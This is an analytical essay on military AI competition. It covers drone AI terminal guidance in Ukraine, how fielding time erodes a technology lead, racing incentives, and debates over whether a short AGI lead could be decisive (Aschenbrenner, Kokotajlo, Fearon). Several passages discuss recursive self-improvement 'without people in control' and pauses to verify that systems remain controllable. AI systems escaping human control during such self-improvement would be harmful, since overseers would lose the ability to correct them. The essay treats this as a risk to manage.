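Steckler groups the obstacles in the US military under eight headings: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. The Pentagon's Replicator programme faced several of these. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and by August 2025 the programme had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, whereas most of the expendable drones used in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft.

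Testing can take longer than building. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew about a year after the Navy ordered it in 2012, but the Navy could not use it in operations until 2019. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%. The cut may get systems to units sooner, but units that don't trust a system may leave it unused, as Apache crews did with the Shadow.

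American forces can also move fast. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a contract for the LUCAS attack drone, which was flying in combat less than a year later. Its designers reverse-engineered it from Iran's Shahed, which was simple enough to copy. In this case, the world's leading military was the fast follower.

A January 2026 Pentagon strategy is meant to make such speed normal. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, the strategy aims to give forces new commercial models within thirty days and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive rules not required by law. Each service and command also had thirty days to name at least three projects modelled on the strategy's lead projects. The institute thinks enforcement will be the hardest part.

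China's government tries to shorten the path from civilian laboratories to the armed forces through a policy called military-civil fusion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence research institutes dominated, but many less traditional suppliers also won contracts. This is good evidence that the Chinese military can buy commercial AI. But contract notices don't record whether a unit ever used the product, and China has not fought a major war since 1979 that could show what works.

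Horowitz himself worries about American adoption. He told Schneider that American companies might lead in AI breakthroughs while their government lags in using them, and that China might "get there later, but adopt the upside faster." The contract data doesn't show whether he is right.

### Drone guidance and precise mass

Ukraine provides the best evidence of how fast a military can adopt AI when it has to. Pilots steer many of its attack drones by video, but jamming often cuts the link to the pilot as the drone nears its target. With AI terminal guidance, the pilot picks the target and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, from about 100 metres to two kilometres, even if the link fails.

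Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, gave Schneider these hit rates:

- Average pilots without AI guidance: perhaps 15–20%
- Elite pilots without AI guidance: up to 70–75%
- Drones with AI guidance: more than 80%, after about 30 minutes of training

These figures come from conversations with operators and developers, not from a controlled trial. A think-tank report that Steckler cites gives a similar range, with AI raising the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, though their precision remained low. Raising the hit rate from 20% to 80% reduces the number of drones needed per hit from five to 1.25. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300. At those hit rates, adding it to a $500 drone would cut the cost of a hit from $2,500 to $1,000.

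It is harder to say how long only Ukraine had this advantage. Both countries' drones contain Nvidia's Jetson processors, which run AI on board, and Russia gets them through the grey market despite export restrictions. But finding these chips in wrecked drones doesn't show when Russian guidance became common or how well it worked, so it can't be used to estimate how many months Ukraine's lead lasted. Russia gained an early advantage in drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block. Ukrainian leaders at first thought these drones too crude, but demand from the front changed their minds and Ukraine copied them.

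Ukraine has cut its testing and approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, which it can do because the drones are cheap. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. Full autonomy is still some way off, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

Horowitz sees these drones as part of a wider shift to what he calls precise mass, meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. Armed forces once had to choose between a few expensive guided weapons and many inaccurate ones. He told Schneider that better AI, better manufacturing and the spread of basic guidance technology now give almost everyone accuracy at lower cost. He expects the same change at sea and in space, and in a May 2026 article for War on the Rocks he urged the US Navy to adopt precise mass.

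Precise mass weakens the complexity objection, because a $500 drone doesn't need to be as perfect as a stealth fighter. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded. He argued that reliable drones were hard to build and that basic countermeasures could defeat them. Ukraine now uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, so he was wrong about how far they would spread, but jamming has shown he was right that they are vulnerable to countermeasures.

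Fielding weapons in large numbers depends on a country's industrial base, as Ding and Dafoe would expect. Chinese drones make up over 80% of the world market, and the United States relies on China for batteries and rare earths. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in America, where the law limits Chinese parts in weapons, is "literally 100 times more expensive." A country that trails in AI models could therefore still field more AI-enabled weapons than the leader.

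### How fielding time changes a lead

A simple sum shows how adoption can outweigh a lead in technology. Fielding time is the time a military needs to turn an available AI capability into something its forces use. If each side starts work when it gets the model, then:

fielded lead = model lag + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time

The numbers below are illustrative, although an eight-month model lag matches the longest of the US government's 2026 estimates for Chinese models.

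| Case | Model lag | Follower's fielding time | Leader's fielding time | Leader's fielded lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower fields somewhat faster | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months | 2 months |
| Follower fields much faster | 8 months | 8 months | 18 months | −2 months |
| Leader halves its fielding time | 8 months | 12 months | 9 months | 11 months |

In the first case, the leader has the capability in service at month 18 and the follower at month 20, so the leader's eight-month lead has shrunk to two months. In the second, the follower has it in service at month 16, two months before the leader, even though the leader had the model first. The third case shows that the leader can gain more by fielding faster than by adding a few months to its model lead.

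The sum treats fielding as a single event and ignores quality. A leader that is two months late may field a better-tested system, or may already have a stronger model on the way. Either side can also prepare before the new model arrives, by collecting data, building the platform and training units with an older model. It may then need only weeks to install the new one. If only the follower has prepared, the leader may have no lead in the field even if its model came eight months earlier.

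## Racing, and the objection that a short lead could be decisive

A state that expects to lose its lead within months has little reason to take risks to gain it. Suppose two equal rivals are developing a technology worth 100 to whoever gets it first. Either can hurry by skipping tests and safeguards, which adds an expected loss of 20 from accidents and bad decisions. If only one hurries, it comes first. If both hurry or neither does, each has an even chance of coming first. The table shows one state's expected payoff, first if the winner keeps the whole prize and then if the loser soon catches up far enough to recover 90.

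| Case | This state's choice | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps everything | Careful | 50 | 0 |
| Winner keeps everything | Hurry | 80 | 30 |
| Follower recovers 90 | Careful | 95 | 90 |
| Follower recovers 90 | Hurry | 80 | 75 |

When the winner keeps everything, each state does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, so both hurry and each ends up with 30 instead of 50. When the follower recovers 90, being first is worth only 10 more than being second, which doesn't justify giving up 20 to hurry. With these numbers, hurrying stops being worthwhile once the follower can recover more than 60. The threshold rises to 80 if each state cares only about its advantage over the other, as rival militaries often do, because a state then loses as much by coming second as it gains by coming first.

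In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz wrote that even if military AI spread quickly, countries would still feel they had to race just to keep up. They would also struggle to measure each other's progress, because an algorithm is much harder to observe than an aircraft carrier under construction, and so they would assume the worst. Based on the table, a state that doesn't know which case it is in should hurry if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the winner keeps everything.

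Kahl and Mitre think being first may not prove decisive as advanced models become easier to get, but they also warn that the United States and China are tempted to cut corners on safety (*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*). Companies can slightly reduce uncertainty about where they stand by publishing their progress. When OpenAI released internal measurements of its models in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the measurements give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A government with a secret military programme is unlikely to be so open.

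### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

The case against racing fails if the follower never gets the chance to recover. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this objection in "The Free World Must Prevail", an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to become good enough to do AI research. Large numbers of them would then improve their successors much faster than people could, until they produced superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts. He calls this an intelligence explosion. Billions of automated scientists could then work on weapons, and he thinks they might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

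His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons and night sights. If AI compressed decades of progress into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be worth as much.

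Aschenbrenner goes further, writing that "it’s plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive." In a fast enough intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it. The leader might not need to build new forces, because superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's military. This seriously challenges Horowitz's argument, because the follower would lose the time it normally gains while the leader turns its model into something soldiers can use.

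The Gulf War is better evidence that a longer lead could be decisive than that a shorter one could. The coalition already had the weapons in service and crews who could use them, but a laboratory that had just built the first superintelligence would have little beyond software. A lead of months could therefore be decisive only if hacking, perhaps with a few drones, was enough to disable a major power.

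Aschenbrenner also shared some of Horowitz's views on diffusion. He thought that China could steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories greatly improved their security, and that someone could explain the essential recipe in a one-hour call. He and Horowitz differed mainly over how much the leader could do before the follower's copy was ready.

### Horowitz on AGI

Horowitz's 2018 and 2020 arguments are about narrow AI, but he commented on AGI in both. In 2018 he accepted that the first country to develop AGI might lock in its economic or military leadership. He thought this unlikely, because AGI would probably not arrive as a single distinct event and others would probably catch up before the leader could do so.

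Two years later, Horowitz was less dismissive. He wrote that an algorithm able to write other algorithms, work in many domains and learn new things without forgetting old ones "would give a first mover a substantial advantage." He didn't say how long the advantage would last, so this doesn't quite contradict his earlier view.

By 2025 he was questioning the idea of a finish line itself. Schneider asked him whether China might attack the United States to stop it from reaching AGI first. Horowitz replied that the scenario rests on three assumptions:

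- AGI arrives as one step, with an immediate jump in capability.
- Second place is worthless, because the jump cancels out everything the rival has.
- Progress is visible, so the attacker knows what to hit and when.

He thought all three might well be wrong. A government with any doubt about them would do better to try to catch up than to start a war with a nuclear power.

This is a good argument against a surprise attack, but it only partly answers Aschenbrenner. A leader can win without its progress being visible, and secrecy might even help it. Aschenbrenner's argument also doesn't require AGI to arrive in one step, since a smooth but very rapid acceleration could also open a large gap. The second assumption is the important one, and whether it holds depends on what happens to a lead when everyone's progress speeds up.

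### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo examined whether a short lead could be decisive without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Kokotajlo started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster.

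Kokotajlo argued that during the industrial era a 30-year lead would have been enough for one great power to conquer the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress were 10 times faster, the equivalent lead would be three years, and at 100 times faster it would be less than four months.

Kokotajlo explained how a project could stay that far ahead with a model in which each project can use all public innovations plus the ones it has kept secret. The project with the most secrets has the most to work with, so it can pull further ahead of the next-best project even though the rest of the world combined innovates faster. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to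 build its first bomb. Even without a sudden jump, he put the chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

A few months later he found a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, each gaining two metres per second every second, the first car is nine metres ahead when the second one starts. Seven seconds later it is 51 metres ahead, but the second car still reaches any given point three seconds after the first.

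A leading project gets many of its ideas from public research, which helps the follower too. Kokotajlo compared this to a strong wind pushing both cars in a race. Suppose the leader is 12 ideas ahead and the follower gains one idea a month, which makes the lead 12 months. If shared progress then speeds up until the follower gains ten ideas a month, even a 20-idea lead lasts only two months. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

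The correction makes a decisive advantage less likely but doesn't rule one out. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably have enough of a lead. That condition is easier to meet when the leading laboratories publish little and keep their best models to themselves for months. A government that took over its country's laboratories and pooled their secrets would be even more likely to meet it.

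### Which kind of lead matters in war

The outcome of a battle depends on the gap in capability when it is fought. The lead in time determines how long the leader has before its rival fields something equivalent. To win a decisive advantage, the leader needs a gap large enough to defeat the rival and enough time to do so. In the example above, the gap grows from 12 ideas to 20 while the time available shrinks from 12 months to two. That combination would suit an attack that takes days, such as shutting down a communications network, much better than the conquest of a large country.

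When a reader of the review suggested that a decisive advantage should depend on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo agreed that this might be the better approach. But counting ideas isn't enough to measure military advantage either, because one new way of finding submarines could matter far more in a war than twenty improvements to a chatbot's politeness.

Recent data suggests that a given lead in time may now correspond to a larger gap between developers' models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates advanced AI, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the measurements OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. OpenAI's loss, measured on its own code, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a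 year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A developer four months ahead of a rival would have had a lead in loss of about 0.007 on the old trend, and would have one of about 0.052 on the new trend.

One would expect this if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but there are other explanations. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. The sudden improvement could come from a backlog of ordinary human research arriving all at once, in which case it may not last.

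Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the loss figures leave out. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models benefit from producing longer outputs.

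The data makes Aschenbrenner's acceleration more plausible but doesn't show that a four-month lead is worth more in practice than it was a year ago. It also covers only one company. If Chinese developers sped up by as much, they could stay the same number of months behind, or even fewer, while the gap in loss widened.

### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that even a huge gap in conventional power might not let one nuclear-armed state defeat another. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that Horowitz helped to edit. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads but can't safely invade, because North Korea might still destroy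 cities in return.

To escape this problem, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse at full scale. For example, if an enemy has 200 weapons and each has a 99% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

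Fearon adds that the weaker side has many countermeasures that don't require AGI. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its plans at random, so no amount of intelligence could predict them. It could also avoid missile defences altogether by smuggling bombs into the enemy's country, as traffickers do with drugs. If new sensors made the oceans transparent, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could keep them in Lake Superior.

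Aschenbrenner anticipated some of this. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces and factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A first strike and a missile defence would also reinforce each other. If a defence stopped 90% of any surviving weapons in the calculation above, the chance that none got through would rise from 13% to about 82%. A single flaw in the command system could also disable many weapons together, so treating each weapon as independent may overstate the attacker's difficulty.

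The best reply to Fearon is that the follower might adapt too slowly. He accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against unchanged forces, and that the other side would need time to adapt. How quickly it adapted would depend on politics and organisation. A six-month lead might therefore matter if the follower needed two years to build decoys and hide more weapons. But governments can foresee this danger and start many of the precautions now. An attacker would also have to trust an untested plan, and an 82% chance of success would still mean an 18% chance of losing at least one city. Few leaders would accept that risk unless they were already close to war.

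Fearon's argument is also limited to attacks on the vital interests of nuclear-armed states. He concedes that a leader in AGI might seize territory that matters less to those states or belongs to countries without nuclear weapons. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that a one-sided advantage in hacking could greatly help conventional operations for a time. A short lead could therefore decide a regional war without giving its holder a decisive strategic advantage.

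Leaders may also act on the fear of a disarming strike even if Fearon is right that such a strike would fail. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. So putting more missiles where a rival can't destroy them, and reassuring rivals, could do more for a country's security than gaining another month's lead in AI.

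### Spending a lead on safety

A lead can also allow time for caution. Aschenbrenner wants democracies to be far enough ahead to use part of their lead this way, perhaps by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that they can control their systems. He thinks a two-year lead would be enough for this and a two-month lead would leave no margin. Most of the 2026 estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. If they are right, a six-month pause would use up most or all of the American lead.

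Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a shorter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation it outlines would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this part of the plan as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in control.

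The cost of the wait depends on how far behind the followers are and whether they wait too. If they don't, and lose no time themselves, the sums for a single wait are:

| Lead before the wait | Lead after 60 days | Lead after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 4 days | −26 days |
| 4 months (about 120 days) | 60 days | 30 days |
| 8 months (about 240 days) | 180 days | 150 days |

The 64-day figure is the gap between the best open-weight model and the public models of American companies in November. Their unreleased models may be further ahead, in which case the wait would take up a smaller share of their lead. But a rule that applied to every much stronger model would require repeated waits, and two waits of 90 days would use up a six-month lead.

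These calculations probably overstate the loss. Followers that learn from American models would also slow down if those models improved more slowly, and developers could spend the waiting period on other work. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised this second problem about Pachocki's separate proposal to base limits on pretraining loss. Laboratories held at such a limit could look for better training methods or get more out of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore treats loss as a useful measure but not a sufficient basis for a limit. If developers made such improvements during Amodei's wait, they would lose less of their lead, but people trying to understand and control the models would also gain less time than the full length of the wait.

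If Horowitz is right, a wait of this length would sacrifice little for most military purposes, since the leader would soon have lost the advantage anyway and could use the time to field what it already has. In Aschenbrenner's view, the wait is more dangerous, because a few months could decide the contest, but also more necessary, because the systems would be much harder to control. An agreement that also bound Chinese developers would ease that conflict, but each side would need a way to check that the other was waiting.
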